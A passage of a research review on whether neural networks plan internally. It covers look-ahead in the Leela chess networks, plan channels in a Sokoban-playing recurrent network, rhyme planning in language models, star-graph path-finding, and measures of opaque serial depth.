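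These filters make look-ahead easier to detect, but the results can't be used to estimate how often Leela uses it in ordinary games. The filters also favour sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17%, where L12H12's special coefficient mattered less than the rest of the head.

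Leela might instead have learned a template for "sacrifice the knight here, then mate with the rook there" and activate both squares together, without working out the position in between. A step-by-step simulation would need to include the opponent's reply, but patching found no special role for it. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter. The results for the rook, bishop and knight heads are harder to explain with templates, because they involve the consequences of a move that hasn't happened. Jenner and colleagues claim that Leela looks ahead along a single line of play. They didn't test whether it compares lines, and they note that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly.

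### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Patching the fifth move's landing square usually had a noticeable effect. For the seventh move, the effect was small and the probe did only slightly better than on a random network, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

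Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves share a landing square, and found that the mechanism varies a good deal between them. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed. When all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect. L12H12 is also more important in positions that lead to checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, is more important in longer lines without checkmate. But L12H12 responds to the same pattern of captures whether it occurs in moves one to three or three to five. This suggests that the network can reuse the mechanism at different distances, even if it only fits certain kinds of position.

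Cruz tested whether Leela looks ahead along more than one line of play, using puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and each move had a clear continuation. Only about 600 of some four million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move.

This is the closest the Leela studies come to finding search, since a single forward pass holds information about two continuations and both affect the choice of move. However, move probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one move raises the combined probability of the others. The test shows that each continuation supports its own first move, but not that the network evaluates the positions at the end of the two lines and compares them. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish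 real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that BT4, a newer Leela network, processes alternative moves largely separately. The study approximated each attention and feedforward layer with a larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units have a clear meaning, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square". For each of the two most probable moves, the researchers identified the 100 units that influenced it most. Only 7% of the units in the two sets combined were in both, and this fell to 1.6% in positions where the network had a clear favourite. In those positions, switching off a unit changed later units for the same move by 67% on average, but those for the other move by only 1.8%.

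Some of this separation follows from the architecture, which calculates each move's score from the squares where the move starts and ends. Even so, the separation means that the network does much of its work on different moves in parallel and compares them mainly through their final scores. This would be a very simple kind of search if each score reflected a calculation of where the move leads.

One of Lin and colleagues' positions shows how unreliable the scores can be. White can give checkmate immediately with the queen, and a program that checked every legal move one step ahead would find it. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. When the researchers removed a white pawn on g2 that was irrelevant to the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. They traced the mistake to units that overvalue certain defensive considerations.

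### Solutions that later layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a similar failure in Leela, the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They read off the move that Leela would choose at intermediate layers if the remaining layers added nothing. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output was wrong. They call these puzzles "forgotten". Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

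The look-ahead mechanism still works in forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square is still unusually important, and L12H12 passes information back from it. Probes predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Most of the overriding happens in the last feedforward layer. In 68% of cases, the network replaces the winning move, typically a check or a capture, with a quiet one. Leela's second output, which estimates the probability of winning, is higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chooses in 97% of forgotten puzzles.

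Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safe play, so they shifted the activations at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift does more than undo the override. Still, a preference for safety appears to cause much of the override.

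The training objective doesn't explain the forgetting. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, the search put 93% of its weight on the correct move. The last layer is useful overall. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2,268 and the version without the last layer 1,670. In most games, the last layer's effect on move choice presumably helps more than it hurts. Even a complete account of the look-ahead mechanism would therefore not be enough to predict the network's moves.

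### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent walks around a small grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. It can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to solve. The agent loses 0.1 points per step and gains 1 for each box it puts on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

The network most studied on Sokoban is the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game's rules. The usual version has three recurrent layers. In each layer, small filters called kernels update the values on each square from those on nearby squares, and the same kernels apply everywhere on the board. The network runs all three layers three times before each move, so it can use the same component repeatedly, unlike an ordinary transformer. It also keeps its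 hidden state from one move to the next.

The DRC's behaviour alone suggests planning. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) gave a DRC extra thinking steps, in which it sees the same position again and its chosen move has no effect. Six such steps at the start of a level raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%. In the levels it could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

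Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to the same square without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Forcing it to take six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then took the same path for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these networks stood still in place of many of the circling steps. These results suggest that most of the circling serves to gain computing time, but they don't show what the network computes.

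### Reading and changing the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe reads only the 32 activations at that square, and these probes did far better than probes on the image of the board.

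The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive passes, the routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first forms a promising route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. The predictions became steadily more accurate over five thinking steps. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans accurately.

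Bush and colleagues then built levels in which either the agent or a box had a short and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors from random probes.

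| Layer changed | Agent's route | Same, random vectors | Box's route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the changes affected more than the next step, and the network formed a new plan along the long route. But these levels were simple and handmade. On standard difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues needed a more precise intervention, which redirected a box 49% of the time. This rose to 82.5% when they tried all the alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without getting the box stuck. Interventions on the agent's own direction worked only 7% of the time, or 21% by the more generous measure. The plan therefore seems to consist mainly of routes for the boxes. A probe could predict at least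 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined the DRC's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that the plan is easier to read than the probes had suggested. The three layers have 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, called path channels, the numbers represent planned moves. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right.

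The network starts a plan when kernels applied to the image activate the path channels on squares near the boxes, the targets and the agent. Plan-extension kernels then extend the plan from these squares. In a "right" channel, one kernel passes activation to the next square on the right, where a pushed box would end up, and another works backward from the target. Weaker kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, which creates turns. Because the kernels for going straight are stronger, a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. The kernels therefore encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a model of the game.

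Walls contribute negative values, which stop a path. The extension kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones, so a dead end weakens the path that led to it. In one level, a path growing backward from the target reached a fork, went straight, turned at a wall and ran into another wall. Negative values then spread back toward the fork and weakened this branch. The other branch grew and met the path from the box. When the researchers changed the negative values at the second wall to positive ones, the network failed to backtrack and planned a route through the wall.

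Channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, so the strongest one suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and then the slightly stronger one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. A separate set of path channels stores moves for later and doesn't take part in this inhibition, so the network can plan to push one box right across a square and later push a second box down through the same square. Other channels turn the boxes' routes into a route for the agent and select its next move.

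Two experiments support the account as a whole. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The original network fails on long zigzag levels much larger than its training levels, but making the path-extending kernels 1.4 times as strong allowed it to solve a 40-by-40 level. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four other networks that they trained separately. However, they call the account partial, and they could not interpret 21 of the channels.

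Since each pass extends a path by only a few squares, a network with fewer layers can compensate by continuing its plan over several moves. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, using similar networks that run their layers only once per move. They applied the probes of Bush and colleagues to a four-layer and a two-layer network. The four-layer network had more complete plans at first, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves, and both played almost equally well. They also trained networks that start afresh at every move. These benefited from more layers but still did worse than the networks that don't start afresh. Much of the planning evidently takes place in activations that the network carries from one move to the next.

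### Whether the Sokoban network searches

Bush and colleagues say that what they saw closely resembles bidirectional search, with many steps running in parallel. Taufeeque and colleagues had concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't search, even if partial plans count as candidates. They had seen the network replace one plan with another, but had never seen it hold two plans at once. They also failed to train a probe that could read a plan's value. The levels where the network needed more thinking time were not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions.

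The mechanism they described a year later explains much of this disagreement. Bush and colleagues were right that the network holds competing routes at the same time and selects between them. They were also right that it performs a form of evaluation, because the negative values from walls weaken routes that can't work. But the competition is between directions on individual squares, and the path channels contain no score for a whole route, which may be why the value probe failed. The spread of activation over the whole board also has little in common with A*, which examines one position after another, so it isn't surprising that the amounts of computation they need don't match.

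The network usually picks the shorter of two routes without measuring the length of either, which is the clearest example of its lack of an overall score. Suppose a path grows by one square per pass from each end. A route with a gap of six squares between box and target closes after three passes, and one with a gap of ten closes after five. By then the shorter route has already suppressed the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

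The DRC therefore optimizes in the sense of improving a candidate step by step, and its search is local and limited. Taufeeque and colleagues go further in the 2025 paper, saying that their work settles whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They point to the planning process and to the path channels, which they compare to a learned value function. This value function differs slightly from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step.

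The DRC is the best-documented example so far of a learned planner, but Hubinger and colleagues' stricter definition requires an explicitly represented objective. The DRC's objective is only partly explicit. Targets and walls set the values that spread through the path channels, but the preference for short routes exists only in the timing. The result also doesn't refute Hobbhahn and Peigné's expectation that transformers use messy heuristics. The DRC's designers made it repeat its layers, whereas Leela, which can't repeat any, has mechanisms that vary with the type of position and sometimes misses a checkmate in one move.

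## Planning inside a language model's forward pass

Planning ahead can help a language model, even though training it to predict the next token would seem to encourage improvising. The model can't take a word back, and some sentences are hard to finish unless the ending is settled early. For example, the second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and end in a rhyme. If the model ignores the rhyme until the last word, there may be no rhyming word that fits. Rhyming poems are therefore a good test of whether language models look ahead, as the chess and Sokoban networks do.

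### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace how the model produced the second line, they approximated its feedforward layers with 30 million units that are easier to interpret, much as Lin and colleagues did for the chess network BT4. The approximating network is called a transcoder, and its units are called features. A feature might respond to a particular word or rhyme sound.

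The researchers found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the rhyme sound of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with the sound and meaning of the poem combining at the last word to favour "rabbit".

They then intervened on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline made endings such as "habit" much more likely. Activating a feature for "green", taken from another poem, could make the line end in "green", although that doesn't rhyme. The same intervention at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" produced a line ending in the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

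The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model used wording that suited "habit".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder has no feature for some of the words. They say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are the successes. The interventions are the strongest evidence because they changed the real model's output. But Haiku's weights aren't public, so other researchers have had to look for the same mechanism in open models.

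### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) splits planning into two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word. For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" may already be active at "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" two words later. That is only forward planning, because the model can write "is" without knowing the capital.

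They looked for both kinds in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In their simplest task, the model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" only because "accountant" comes after it. In a second task, the model has to choose "is" or "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting activated features for saying "an". Setting the planning features to zero made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases that a model had got wrong. Neither intervention did much when the right word was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default. The effects became much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the representation of "accountant" works partly through the features for "an", not just by resembling the representation of "an".

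The smaller models failed even when they could compute the answer, and produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". Models of every size did poorly on a similar task with the Spanish articles "el" and "la", and had few planning features for it.

These results all concern planning one word ahead. Results for couplets, which would require planning across a whole line, were mostly negative. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, usually without preparing for the rhyme early in the line. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

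Hanna and Ameisen also replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the condition for forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the altered and the original lines, then had the model complete them while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the altered wording hadn't made that rhyme more likely.

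They did find signs of planning over short phrases. Activating a feature for "night" in the middle of a children's story sometimes produced "in the night", with "in the" apparently chosen to lead up to "night". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10% of such attempts produced coherent text that contained the word and had adapted to it.

### Information that a probe can read

A model may represent a coming rhyme at the end of the first line without ever using that representation. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, probes on the newline token predicted the coming rhyme word clearly better than probes on the next token. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

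They then patched the newline with activations from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. This had a large effect only in Gemma-3-27B, which wrote the other rhyme 63% of the time when they patched layer 33. Patching the rhyme word itself works until about layer 30, after which patching the newline works instead. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the newline, and replacing what they pass along was enough to change the rhyme 57% of the time. These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the other models is large. With all layers patched at once, the newline changed the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% in every other model.

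The table combines these patching results for Qwen3 with Hanna and Ameisen's results on one-word planning.

| Qwen3 model (weights) | Writes "an" when needed | Writes "is" when needed | Takes the new rhyme: last word patched | Takes the new rhyme: newline patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Never | Rarely | 1% | 7% |
| 1.7 billion | Never | Rarely | 15% | 2% |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Slightly below chance | 42% | 7% |
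| 8 billion | Sometimes | Always | 53% | 2% |
| 14 billion | Usually | Always | 63% | 7% |
| 32 billion | Usually | Always | 76% | 1% |

Planning one word ahead improves with model size, while patching the newline has almost no effect at any size. Patching the last word has a larger effect in larger models, but this is weak evidence of planning. Patching that word in an early layer is almost the same as changing it in the prompt, and a model that improvised its rhymes would also respond to that change.

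In *What's the Plan?*, the most optimistic study of open models, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report planning in all 23 models they tested, including some with only a billion weights. They steered each model by adding the average difference between activations for two rhyme sounds. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. For the other models, the steering results fit improvisation as well as they fit planning.

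Maar and colleagues have better evidence of backward planning from another test. They deleted the first line and the final word from couplets a model had written, then had the model fill in the missing word. In every model, the original rhyme sound came back more often than chance, so the words before the rhyme do make it more likely. Hanna and Ameisen may have missed a small effect because they left in the first line, which the model could still use to find a rhyme. Some of the effect could also come from short phrases such as "in the night", or from the subject of the poem.

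The two studies also differ on the choice between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues could shift this choice in all 23 models by steering at the end of a question, while the smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a" without steering. Steering with an added vector can reveal a connection that the model doesn't normally use. The vector may also have carried information about the article itself.

Claims about planning over longer stretches that rest on probes are weaker. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, had two open models list random guesses of people's heights, and found that activations predicted later guesses increasingly well as the list grew. They didn't intervene on the activations, and predictability alone is poor evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict the later numbers when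 a model counts by twos, which needs no plan. Hanna and Ameisen also trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. These worked fairly well for some models, but transplanting the activations from another prompt produced that prompt's animal less than 10% of the time.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models as the models wrote out their reasoning on 12 tasks. In one task, the model had to count how often a digit occurred and say whether the total was even or odd. The probes' accuracy at predicting the answer stayed around chance until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped above 90%. On easier questions, the probes detected rough early signals of the answer. On the counting task, the model might have encoded a plan that these probes couldn't read, but the simpler explanation is that it had no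 answer until it finished counting.

### Path-finding on star graphs

Star graphs are a better test than poems of how many steps ahead a model can work, because the number of steps is known exactly for a star graph but not for a rhyme. In a star graph, several branches of equal length start from one central node. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the centre and the node at the end of one branch, and has to name the first node after the centre on that branch.

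Suppose the connections are 9–1, 7–5, 2–8, 3–9, 5–2 and 7–3, the centre is 7 and the target is 8. Node 8 connects to 2, node 2 to 5, and node 5 to the centre, so the answer is 5. The nodes next to the centre, 3 and 5, look alike until one follows a branch to its end. The target is three steps from the centre here, and longer branches require more steps.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, introduced the task and found that transformers failed completely when trained to write out the whole path. During this training, the model always sees the correct earlier nodes, so it can find every node after the first by looking up a single connection, without looking ahead. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that once the model learns this shortcut, only the first node still provides a training signal. When Bachmann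 and Nagarajan hid the earlier nodes, the shortcut no longer worked, and models did learn to choose the first node. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language training discourages planning in the same way. A model that fails to predict "an" still sees the correct article before it has to predict "accountant".

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the shortcut by asking only for the first node. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth, without showing it any intermediate steps, and switched off written reasoning. The last row of the table comes from *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024), which mixed easy and hard problems in training.

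| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch on one depth | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on one depth | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned on one depth | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on one depth | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Solved examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Small transformers | Trained from scratch on mixed depths | At least 15 |

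The small transformer first learned to name some neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing among the branches. On three-step graphs with up to five branches, its accuracy then jumped to nearly 100%. On four-step graphs, its accuracy never jumped, and it began to memorize its training examples. Giving it 16 or 32 layers instead of 8 didn't help.

One likely reason is that training doesn't reward partial progress, since a model that can trace only two of four steps still can't identify the right branch. When training includes shallow problems, the model can learn one step from them and then reuse it on deeper problems.

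Executing a deep strategy is easier than discovering it. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on five-step graphs, and the models could then solve some eight-step graphs. Training them directly on six, seven or eight steps left them at chance. Xu and colleagues also trained the small transformer to write out the intermediate steps, then gradually removed the writing. It could then solve six-step graphs with two branches in a single pass, twice the depth it had discovered without this training.

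These numbers don't establish the limits of current models. Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's best model, and they fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 examples. They argue that more data probably wouldn't remove such a sudden failure, but can't rule it out.

The transformers trained on mixed depths used a method that Saparov and colleagues call path merging. Each token position stores a set of nodes reachable from one node. In each layer, a position can copy the set stored at another position and merge it with its own. Each merge can double the number of steps a set covers, so three merges can extend it from one step to eight. The trained networks didn't always make the largest merge available, but they had more layers than they needed. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer in which each extra layer similarly doubles how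 far ahead the model can check before a move. Its proof that training finds the method covers only the two-layer version, so it doesn't show that deeper transformers learn it.

### A copy of the circuit for each candidate

Hobbhahn and Peigné argued that an algorithm with many steps would need near-copies of itself in many layers. A related argument applies to evaluating candidates in parallel. At a given token position, each layer applies its weights once, to one vector, so a model can't pass five possible next sentences through the same evaluating circuit one after another. To evaluate them in parallel, it needs five copies of the circuit, each reading a different part of the vector, and it has to learn all five during training. This makes a transformer poorly suited to search within one token position.

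The number of weights needed to compare candidates in parallel depends on how complicated the evaluation is. Every language model already compares its whole vocabulary in parallel when it chooses a token, using a separate set of weights for each candidate. For Qwen3-32B, Ma and Rui list a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and vectors of 5,120 numbers, so computing one dot product per token takes about 778 million weights. A model of this size has room for that many. But one dot product can only measure how well a token fits the current vector, and a circuit that worked out what each candidate would lead to would be much larger.

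The argument also applies only within one position. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a single circuit can evaluate candidates in parallel if each has its own position. Path merging uses this parallelism to extend the sets at many positions at once. Leela can use it too, since its tokens are the squares of the board. In a language model, the alternatives often don't have their own positions. For example, the two possible endings of a poem's next line are not in the prompt, so the model has to represent both at the newline token.

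The star-graph results don't contradict the argument, but they barely test it. If copying a circuit for each branch were the main obstacle, adding branches should hurt more than adding steps, but the larger models handled ten branches easily and failed on depth. However, they may not have examined the branches at all, since only one path leads back from the target, and following it doesn't require comparing branches. When the small transformer solved graphs with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on that path. On graphs that were too deep for the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B, 95% of its errors were nodes on the correct branch but at the wrong position. Xu and colleagues' "planning depth" is therefore the number of steps a model can chain together, and is little evidence of its ability to search.

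The "rabbit" and "habit" features in Haiku come closest to a comparison of alternatives. Both candidates are active at the same position, and suppressing one leads the model to choose the other. This simple kind of selection is consistent with the argument because each word has its own features. But no experiment has shown that the model works out how each line would continue and chooses the better one. The rhyme sound may activate every word linked to it, with the carrot in the first line giving "rabbit" an advantage. To show that the model compares the lines, researchers would have to find a representation of how good each line would be and reverse the choice by changing only that representation.

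## Serial reasoning in written text and in hidden states

A language model can write down two candidate lines of a poem, read them back and choose the better one, instead of comparing them inside one forward pass. Because it reuses the same weights for each candidate and each step, this search isn't limited by the fixed number of layers and doesn't need a separate copy of a circuit for each candidate, as a search inside a forward pass would. People can also read the text. How much a model can do before it has to write something down depends on its architecture, and some recent designs let it do more.

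### Why long calculations go through the text

In an ordinary transformer, information moves up through the layers and across from earlier tokens to later ones. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 produced for every earlier token, but never what layer 30 produced. The cache of keys and values therefore can't extend any chain of steps beyond the number of layers.

Information from the last layer can return to the first only through the token that the model writes. One token from a vocabulary of about 150,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream of a large model has thousands of numbers per token. A calculation that needs more serial steps than the layers can perform has to pass its intermediate results through written tokens, although it can use many of them.

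This limit applies to steps that depend on one another. A model can shorten some long calculations, but not all, by doing parts of them in parallel, as in path merging.

### Gradient descent with written steps

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much written steps help in a simple case. Their network, a single linear attention layer, reads examples of a linear function and has to output the function's weight vector. They prove that without intermediate steps, the best such layer takes a single gradient step, as Ahn and colleagues found for layers that predict a target. With 20 examples in 10 dimensions, their formulas imply that this step leaves 11/31 (about 35%) of the squared error on average.

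With a chain of thought, the layer adds its estimate to the end of the sequence, reads the longer sequence, and adds a new estimate that is one gradient step better. For the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ used earlier, with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimates would be 0.5, 0.875, 1.156 and so on. After ten steps the estimate would reach 1.89, close to the true slope of 2, without any change to the layer's weights.

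Huang and colleagues trained the layer on sequences of correct gradient steps, and its weights came to match the ones they had constructed, up to a scale factor. Its error was close to zero with ten steps and kept falling as they raised the number of steps to 40. They also proved that the trained layer can take more steps than it was trained on, and that it still works when the inputs vary somewhat more or less than they did in training.

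In this system the context holds the candidate, the activations compute each improvement, and the weights contain the rule. But the network learned by imitating an optimizer that the researchers ran, so the result doesn't show that a model would discover gradient descent while learning to write. The "written" steps are also vectors of exact numbers instead of words, and people can read them only because training fixed what each number means.

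### Search written out as text

In *Stream of Search*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on searches written in a form closer to ordinary text. They used Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 16, a written search might try 5 × 3 = 15, find that 15 and 2 can't make 16, go back, and try 5 + 3 = 8 and then 8 × 2 = 16.

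One model trained on texts produced by programs with different search strategies, including dead ends and searches that never reached the target. It solved about half of new problems, while a model trained only on correct solutions solved about a quarter. After further training that rewarded success, the first model solved 36% of a set of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the programs could solve.

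This is search in the strict sense, because the text contains several candidates, a check against the target and a selection. But the forward passes still determine which branch the model tries next, so a reader can see what it tried but not always why. Some searches are also hard to learn even when the model can write them out. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues found that their small transformers still had trouble learning to search larger graphs this way.

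### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers gives only a rough idea of how much a model can compute without writing, partly because "layer" has no agreed definition. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a more exact measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a model can carry out between steps that people can read.

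To calculate it, they describe the network as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of operations on its longest path, and the depth of a network is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{\text{circuits } C}\;\max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C}\text{length}(P)$$

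A limit on circuit size excludes giant tables that list the right output for every input. For a language model, every written token usually counts as readable, so only the path from one token to the next is measured.

Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

| Stage | Multiply by weights | Add the results | Set negatives to zero | Depth |
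|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Widening the hidden layers therefore adds very little depth. With eight units per hidden layer, each of these additions would take three steps, and the depth would rise only to 11.

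Finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the circuit that follows from the network's normal design, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. They calculated these bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models and wrote a program that calculates them automatically.

| Model | Bound with $T$ tokens of context | At the longest context | Automatic bound |
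|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the context adds between 8 and 20 operations.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a quick approximation for standard transformers:

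$$\text{layers}\times\big(4\lceil\log_2 \text{vector length}\rceil + \lceil\log_2 \text{context length}\rceil + 17\big)$$

For GPT-3, with 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and a context of 2,048 tokens, this comes to 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found no open model with a written chain of thought whose depth is above 17,000. Another counting method, which *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* takes from the researcher Fabien Roger, gives GPT-3 only about 400 serial operations, so depth figures are comparable only if they come from the same method.

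All of these numbers describe capacity. The automatic program computes the bound from the architecture alone, so a model with random weights gets the same bound as a trained one. A high bound leaves room for a long search, but the model may not perform one.

A low bound would be more informative, since it would rule out some computations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve a standard planning problem in which actions have uncertain results. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. But this theory concerns how the difficulty of problems grows with their size, so it doesn't settle whether a depth of 10,000 is low. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving asked experts on circuit complexity and reported that a depth bound must be very low to be of much use. Path merging shows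 why, since it lets a network search many steps ahead in a few layers.

### How depth grows in other architectures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also compared how depth grows in different types of model. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the length of the vectors, $T$ the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps.

| Architecture | What carries unreadable information forward | Growth of opaque depth |
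|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | Layers within one forward pass | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | Layers, and a hidden state passed from token to token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Continuous latent reasoning | Final vectors fed back in as the next input | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
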